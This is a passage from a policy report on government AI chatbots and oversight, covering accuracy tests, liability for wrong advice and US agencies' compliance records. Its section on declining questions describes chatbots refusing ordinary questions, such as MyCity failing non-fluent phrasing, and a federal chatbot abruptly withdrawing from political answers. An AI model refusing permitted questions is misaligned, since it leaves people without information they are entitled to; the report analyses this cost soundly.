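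Two larger pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK phone app over four weeks, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions that the chatbot was meant to cover. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, so an answer that covered half of the question failed.

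The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in the app without publicity on March 26, 2026, and officially launched it on May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The chatbot was still available only in the app, and GDS planned to test it on the website later in 2026.

In May, LITRG, a group that helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the chatbot and found serious mistakes about tax. It asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax. The chatbot said no, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. LITRG also asked whether an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension should repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a plain no and only later mentioned that total income matters. Someone with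 the same pension and £5,000 of rental income would be over the £35,000 limit, but might stop reading after the first line. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) suggests that accuracy on tax is below 90%, but acknowledges that the test was much smaller than GDS's.

The results of these tests can't be ranked against each other, because the testers asked different questions and counted different things.

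| Chatbot | Who scored it | Answers scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity, 2025 | The city's technology office | 48 | Giving any answer | 25 of 48 |
| Charlie, rule-based, 2025 | Auditor General | 6 | An accurate answer | 2 of 6 |
| CRA generative version, 2025 | CRA | Not given | Not given | About 90% |
| AI Answers, second trial, 2025 | Experts | 994 | No error | 95% |
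| GOV.UK Chat, latest figure | Experts and software | 1,338 reviewed in the app pilot | Meeting every GOV.UK content standard | 90% |

GOV.UK Chat might well score above 95% on the Canadian definition, or AI Answers below 90% on the British one.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts set the most demanding accuracy target, for a chatbot meant to guide people through probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. "We need to be 100% accurate," said Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, as quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*.

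No test can show that a chatbot meets that target. Versions of the Alaska court system's chatbot produced hallucinations and unexpected results, according to *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (Perlo, 2026). The project was planned for three months but took more than 15, a delay that a consultant on the project attributed to the care needed to get it right. *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* (Landymore) reports that the team eventually said it had shifted its goals "a little bit". The team released the assistant in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

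Alaska's courts were reasonable to give up on 100% accuracy, but they could have replaced it with something more specific than a slightly lower goal. For example, they could have required no errors in a long test on which form to file and by when, and accepted a stated error rate on background questions. Alaska also had an advantage over GDS because its chatbot covers one legal procedure. A few court clerks could list most of the situations people ask about, which nobody could do for the 80,000 pages of guidance on GOV.UK.

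### Compared with call-center staff

The alternative to a chatbot is often a phone call, and the people who answer also make mistakes. For the same audit, Canada's Auditor General called the CRA 167 times between February and May 2025 with general questions. Agents answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes.

Those figures look far worse than the generative chatbot's 90%, but other measurements of the same staff gave very different results. In the auditors' sample of recorded calls from real taxpayers, agents were accurate on 50% of general questions about individual taxes and 93% of questions about a person's own account. The CRA's reviewers, who scored about 130,000 calls, put overall accuracy at 94%. To compare agents with the chatbot fairly, the CRA would have to ask both the same questions and have people grade the answers without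 knowing which came from the chatbot.

Agents can do things the public chatbot can't, such as looking at the caller's file. But in 2024–25 callers waited 31 minutes on average to reach one, and the phone system diverted 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. For many people, the realistic alternative to the chatbot was searching the website themselves.

Anatoliy Gruzd, a Canadian researcher on digital technology, told The Canadian Press that the CRA should first make sure its agents answer correctly, because chatbots depend on accurate data from agents. This objection would be strong if the chatbot had learned from recorded calls, but the generative version draws on the agency's web pages, so the accuracy of those pages matters more than that of the agents' answers.

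### Four substitutes for an officer

The first safeguard is to answer only from official pages. GOV.UK Chat searches government guidance, gives the relevant passages to a language model and instructs it to use nothing else, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The software also checks each answer before the user sees it. These measures prevent many made-up claims, but the chatbot can still leave out an important condition, as it did with the gift to a sister. It can also repeat mistakes from the official pages. During the third trial of AI Answers, one Canadian department discovered that its website gave outdated instructions for submitting forms.

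Showing sources lets users do some of the checking themselves, but the links need to be precise. Departments that reviewed AI Answers complained most often that links led to a general topic page. Kim and colleagues also found in their experiment that many users don't open the links.

A chatbot can also decline to answer questions. GOV.UK Chat first sorts questions by type so that it can refuse harmful ones and requests for personal advice. If the guidance covers only part of a question, it gives a partial answer, and if a question is ambiguous, it asks what the person means. An officer would do the same if asked "When are taxes due?", since the date depends on who is asking.

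The last substitute is a human officer. People who have signed in to their CRA account can ask the chatbot for a live agent, who receives a summary of the conversation. This is a good design, though the summary also needs to be accurate. Live agents work only on weekdays and don't take questions about business income or capital gains, so people still have to phone about those. GOV.UK Chat had no such handover at launch.

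### The cost of declining too often

A chatbot can avoid errors by refusing questions, so its accuracy figure means little without the share of questions it answers. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions it is meant to cover. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of the questions it is meant to cover get an accurate answer.

Suppose a stricter filter prevents 10 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions but also blocks 100 right ones. If those 100 people phone instead and wait 31 minutes each, they lose about 52 hours, worth a little over $1,000 at $20 an hour. The filter is worth having if each wrong answer would have cost someone $240, but not if it would only have sent them to an office at the wrong time. An agency should therefore set the filter by topic, strict for deadlines and lenient for opening hours.

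Refusals also affect some people more than others. MyCity's chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors put the words in a more usual order. People who write English least fluently were the most likely to be refused, and many of them would probably also find the phone line harder to use.

Agencies can decline questions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the US government launched a general chatbot on September 29, 2026, at America.gov, a site it wants to make the main portal for federal services. At first the chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls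 back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Some people suspected interference by the administration, but users can't tell from a refusal why a chatbot gave it. Publishing the list of declined topics, with reasons, would help users understand refusals.

### A wrong filing deadline

Most Canadians must file their tax return by April 30, but self-employed people have until June 15. Suppose a chatbot tells an employee who owes $4,000 that the deadline is June 15, and the employee files that day. The penalty is $240 (5% of the amount owed plus 1% for each full month of delay), plus interest. The chatbot took the date from an official page, so a check that the answer matches its source could easily miss the error.

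The US rules don't make clear whether a tool like this is high-impact. OMB's definition depends on whether an output is a principal basis for a decision or action. The taxpayer relied completely on the chatbot in deciding to wait, but no official relied on it, since the penalty follows automatically from the filing date. OMB's wording doesn't clearly limit the test to the agency's own decisions, so a US agency with such a chatbot could defend either classification. VA has classed its public chatbot as high-impact, which suggests that the broader reading is workable.

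Other frameworks mostly leave general information out:

- Telling someone a deadline isn't a decision about a client, so Canada's directive wouldn't apply even if it covered the CRA.
- A chatbot that explains the rules probably isn't on the EU's high-risk list, but one that asks for someone's income and tells them they qualify for a benefit could be.
- The UK's requirement to publish a record does cover tools that deal directly with the public, whether or not a decision follows.

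The broader reading of OMB's definition is better because people who ask a chatbot about a deadline usually don't know it, while an officer who gets a wrong deadline from an AI tool may know the right one. Treating every public chatbot as high-impact would be excessive, though, since many questions are about things like office addresses. An agency could list answers about deadlines, eligibility, amounts and penalties as a separate high-impact use.

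For those answers, it could also bring back the old Charlie's one real advantage, that a person can check a script before the public sees it. If an official approved 50 sentences on deadlines, the generative chatbot could work out what someone was asking and display the matching one. It might still pick the wrong sentence, so it should first ask whether the person is self-employed.

### Who bears the loss

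In the United States, people who follow wrong advice from the government usually bear the loss themselves. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, lost six months of pension because he took extra work after a Navy personnel office gave him out-of-date information about how much a pensioner could earn. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official can't entitle anyone to money that Congress hasn't authorized. Federal law also blocks most claims for damages over false statements by the government.

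Tax penalties are a partial exception. The Internal Revenue Service must cancel a penalty caused by its incorrect written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. But the law refers to advice from an officer or employee, and a chatbot probably does not count as either.

Tax lawyer David Rotfleisch told the radio station CJME that people in Canada who file incorrectly after bad advice from a CRA call center have no legal recourse. They can ask the CRA to cancel penalties and interest that resulted from incorrect information it provided, and it decides case by case. The employee in the example could get the $240 back, but would have to apply and show what the chatbot said. LITRG sensibly advises people to take screenshots.

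A government is often in a safer legal position than Air Canada was in 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had misstated the rules on bereavement fares, although the correct rules were elsewhere on its website. "That can't happen to government," said Kevin Kim, then New York's commissioner for small businesses, who was worried about losing the public's trust.

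The effect of disclaimers varies by country. They change little in the US, where the user already bears most losses. In *CRA's online chat services*, the Canada Revenue Agency tells chatbot users to "use this information at your own risk". The agency can still cancel a penalty, but an official could cite the disclaimer as a reason to refuse. British courts sometimes hold a tax authority to what it told a taxpayer, if the statement was clear and unqualified. A chatbot answer that comes with a warning to check the guidance will rarely meet that standard.

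A warning to check the chatbot's answers is fair when checking is easy, such as when the right page is one click away. It is less fair when the agency knows that people trust its name, and when people who phone to check may wait half an hour and still get a wrong answer from the agent.

Agencies could instead promise to cancel any late-filing penalty that their chatbot caused. They would need to store each answer under a reference number so that people could prove what they were told. AI Answers already displays a number for each chat. If one in 10,000 of the CRA's 1.5 million answers had led to a $240 penalty, the promise would have cost $36,000 over those five months, compared with the more than $18 million the CRA has spent on Charlie since 2018.

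## Whether agencies carry out the checks, and how errors are found later

US agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the seven minimum practices to every high-impact use or stop using the AI. The main public evidence of whether they did so is their own answers on OMB's inventory form, most of which are blank.

### What agencies reported

AI Analytics counted the answers for the 445 high-impact uses in OMB's 2025 file.

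| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

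Many of the blanks are legitimate, because OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed uses, not for pilots or tools in development. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

The file also seems out of date. In April, VA answered all the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and said it had complied, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. OMB's file shows only 45 completed tests across the government, so it probably doesn't include VA's new answers. If VA had tested all 90 and none were already in the count, the total would rise to 135, or 30% of the 445.

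Neither AI Analytics nor Brookings gives separate safeguard figures for generative tools. OMB's form has a field for the type of AI, so a researcher could probably calculate them from the file. But those figures would leave out most of the everyday drafting and summarizing that agencies report collectively.

### Ways to meet the deadline

An agency could meet the April deadline by completing the practices, but also by retiring the tool, moving it back to a pilot, or reclassifying it as not high-impact.

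The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the requirements, and VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. In July, ICE moved a license plate tool back to a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2025. FedScoop reported that ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress".

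Retiring an unready tool serves the deadline's purpose. Energy's decision could also be right if staff use Copilot mostly for email, though the example of VA's doctors shows how easily people can start using a general-purpose chat tool for more serious work. The change to the license plate tool is harder to defend, because OMB exempts only pilots of limited scale and duration, and ICE gave no reason for the new label.

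When FedScoop checked in April, Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no update. Homeland Security posted one in July. Justice still had not by August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). In January the FBI, which is part of Justice, had not completed any of the practices for its nine deployed high-impact uses. MeriTalk reports that other parts of the department also described their practices as under way. The FBI may have done more than it has published, since its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said a review board handles testing for each use. Noyes also said the bureau had approved 139 uses, compared with the 50 in its January inventory.

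Homeland Security had a partial excuse, because government shutdowns had disrupted its work twice in the year before the deadline. But agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024. In late 2024, 206 of the 227 high-stakes uses at the time received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk. Agencies most often wanted more time to complete independent evaluations and impact assessments and to reduce new risks. OMB offered no extensions under the 2025 memo.

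Waivers are rare, or at least rarely published. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans that FedScoop found in 2025 reported an approved waiver. By April 2026, FedScoop had found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department lists that tool as not high-impact, in which case it didn't need a waiver. OMB kept the same two grounds for waivers, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes them as more permissive than before.

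The small number of waivers isn't evidence of good compliance. An agency that keeps using a tool before completing the required practices should either have a waiver or be running a genuine pilot. A waiver is more useful to outsiders because the agency must publish which practice is missing and why.

### What auditors found

A completed form doesn't prove that an agency tested well, and it can conflict with what the agency tells reporters. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory showed that it was still developing monitoring and had not completed an independent review.

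For *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they could be high-impact and asked for the documents showing how the department had classified them. The department's information office had not performed or documented the reviews. It also had no policy on generative AI, which was due in December 2025, and had not implemented the minimum practices.

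The inspectors chose the eight uses deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is across the department's 82 operational uses. It also doesn't show that all eight were high-impact. But if nobody has assessed a use, its absence from the high-impact class isn't evidence that its risk is low. The department agreed to require an impact assessment template for every use, with a target date of September 30, 2026.

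The inventories are incomplete, so there may be more than 445 high-impact uses. GAO found missing or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. More recently, GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service had left out several AI tools that its officials said were meant to help build criminal cases.

These audits examined records rather than outputs. Canada's Auditor General did check answers from the tax agency's chatbot, but asked it only six questions. VA's inspector general would learn more about accuracy by comparing 300 AI summaries with the patients' charts than by reviewing the forms for all 90 deployed uses.

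### What suppliers disclose

Agencies often can't answer questions about a tool without help from the company that sold it. According to Brookings, contractors had a part in developing 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which developer information was available.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what suppliers tell state and local governments that ask about their products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of such governments, has a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. The researchers scored 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials.

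Suppliers were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 fact sheets gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. The numbers other suppliers gave were often hard to interpret. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could mean 90% on difficult cases from a real office or on easy questions the company wrote itself. Another answered the performance question by saying its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent.

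Suppliers had understandable reasons to hold back information. The coalition publishes many of the fact sheets in a searchable registry, so a company that admits a weakness may lose a sale to one that doesn't. Suppliers also worried about legal risk and giving information to competitors. The coalition mainly checks that the fact sheets are complete, not that the answers are accurate. Some officials weren't interested in technical details and just wanted to know what problem the product solved.

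Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the fact sheets work better as the start of a conversation than as evidence of quality. For example, if a supplier writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, an official can ask who does the review and what they look at. This is sensible advice for a small city with little bargaining power, but a federal department spending millions of dollars can make test results a condition of the contract.

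GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that agencies should test a product before they award a contract and be able to monitor it afterwards. OMB encourages this in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the procurement memo (M-25-22) it issued on the same day as M-25-21. Independent evaluations should use data that the supplier can't see and that closely resembles what the tool will handle in practice. The contract should include terms on testing and risk management.

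That is much better than asking a company to describe its own test, but agencies have had trouble doing it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a planning tool quickly and bought it through an existing contract, but then couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award. VA officials told GAO that they lacked the technical expertise to decide how to compare bids for a tool that supports decisions on veterans' benefits. Testing is possible, though. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, runs chat models through a set of reliability tests before awarding multiyear contracts.

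The later memo on "unbiased" AI, M-26-04, adds documentation requirements for language models. Agencies must request a model card that includes scores on standard benchmarks, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may also ask how the company trained the model and whether a third party has modified it, but should avoid demanding its weights (the numerical settings that make it work). The Department of Energy (2026) has since turned the memo into mandatory purchasing rules.

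Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies too little scrutiny to existing contracts. Self-evaluation would be less worrying if agencies always also ran the tests in M-25-22.

### How errors come to light after release

Even a well-tested tool will make some errors that nobody catches in time. Whether the agency learns about them later depends on who looks and what records it has kept.

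**Complaints** reveal errors that readers can recognize. They work best for public material, which anyone can check. Reporters found the illegal advice in New York City's chatbot, a legal assistant found the false references in the teen pregnancy notices, and an academic found the ones in Deloitte's report. A benefit letter may have only one reader, who often has no reason to doubt it. Complaints also miss most omissions and nearly all errors in the reader's favor, since few people report being overpaid.

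Appeals can reveal errors and correct decisions, but fewer people appeal than notice an error. Suppose 1,000 refusals rest on a wrong income figure. If 40% of the applicants notice, and a quarter of those have the time, money and confidence to appeal, the agency receives 100 appeals. Some errors, such as stating too short an appeal deadline, also prevent the appeals that would reveal them, so the agency could mistake a low number of appeals for a sign that its letters are accurate.

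**Incident reports** from staff can include errors the public would never see because someone corrected them before release. But the reports miss errors staff don't notice, and busy staff may fix a mistake without reporting it. VA's reporting system had no category for AI. Telling only the supplier about a problem isn't enough. FEMA staff told a company that its tool for assessing disaster damage from images had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. They kept no record, so GAO warns that other FEMA staff using the same contract may not benefit from what their colleagues learned.

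**Random re-checks** are the only one of these methods that can estimate an error rate, because the agency chooses the cases instead of waiting for somebody to object. Suppose staff compare 100 random letters a month with the files and the law, and spot every error. If 2% of letters have a wrong deadline, staff have an 87% chance of finding at least one in the first month. If an error affects only one letter in 2,000, the chance is 5% in a month and 45% over a year. Agencies therefore also need incident reports or deliberate tests to find rare but dangerous errors. Re-checks also miss mistakes in the file itself, which the applicant is more likely to notice.

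Once an agency knows about an error, labels on AI-drafted documents help it find the other people affected, though they don't detect errors themselves. If a tool confused two benefit programs between March and May, a label with the tool's name, version and date lets staff pull every letter it drafted in those months. VA had no such labels on its AI-drafted notes. A label is much less useful if it appears on everything or just says that AI may have helped. Labels also don't help when staff paste text from a chat tool without adding one.

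Saved prompts and drafts show where an error came from. If the prompt contained an outdated 30-day rule, the agency needs to correct the prompt and search for other letters with the same mistake. If the draft correctly gave 60 days and the officer changed it to 30, the problem is the officer's knowledge of the law. California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report partly for this kind of comparison. But saved prompts may contain medical or financial details, which the agency then has to protect. The Department of Transportation (2026) applies the National Archives' retention schedules to records that AI generates or uses. For a refusal letter, it makes sense to keep the prompt and draft at least until any appeal is over.

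### Moving a use to a higher class

Errors in live use can show that the original classification was wrong, but agencies seem to lower a use's classification more often than they raise it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had left the high-stakes classes and eight had entered them. In its July update, Homeland Security raised the classification of one use, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine. FedScoop reports that the department published information about the tool's safeguards but no reason for the change. Neither Brookings nor FedScoop mentions a measured error rate as the reason for any of these changes.

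An agency should move a use to a higher-stakes class when errors show that the output has more influence, or can do more harm, than the agency assumed. A high error rate alone isn't a good reason to move it. If a tool garbles one in five summaries of staff meetings, the office should fix it or stop using it, but the stakes are still low. A clean record isn't a good reason to move a use to a lower class either, because a tool that helps diagnose cancer is high-impact even after a year without a known mistake.

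Suppose a benefits office receives 60,000 letters a year. An AI tool writes a one-line summary of each, and clerks use the summaries to decide which team gets each letter. The office regards this as ordinary summarizing and reports it collectively. Then three people complain that their benefits stopped even though they had written to appeal. Staff find that each letter mentioned both a new address and an appeal, but its summary mentioned only the address. Clerks had sent the letters to the address team, which updated the addresses and closed the letters.

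Three complaints are enough to show the problem is serious, but not how common it is. The office has kept the summaries, so it compares 300 randomly chosen letters with their summaries. Six summaries (2%) left out an appeal or a change in income. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 400 to 2,600 letters a year.

The office should now class the use as high-impact. It had assumed that the summaries only saved clerks some reading, but they determined whether anyone treated a letter as an appeal. Closing the letter on the basis of the summary affected someone's access to benefits. The use would be high-impact even if the error rate were 0.5%. The 2% error rate matters for deciding how urgently to act and how much checking to pay for.

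The office should first find the people already affected. Software can search the 60,000 original letters for words such as "appeal" and "disagree". If it flags 4,000, reading them at three minutes each takes 200 hours. Some people will have appealed without using those words, so the office should also review the letters of everyone whose benefits stopped. Until the office has fixed the tool, clerks should read each letter before sending it anywhere.

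The office can then test a new version on letters that contain two requests, which its original tests may not have included. It should also re-check 100 letters a month and publish the new classification with the reason for it. The office could also require a review of a tool's class after even one confirmed loss of benefits.

The use could later move back down if a person read every letter in full before closing it and the office regularly checked that this happened.
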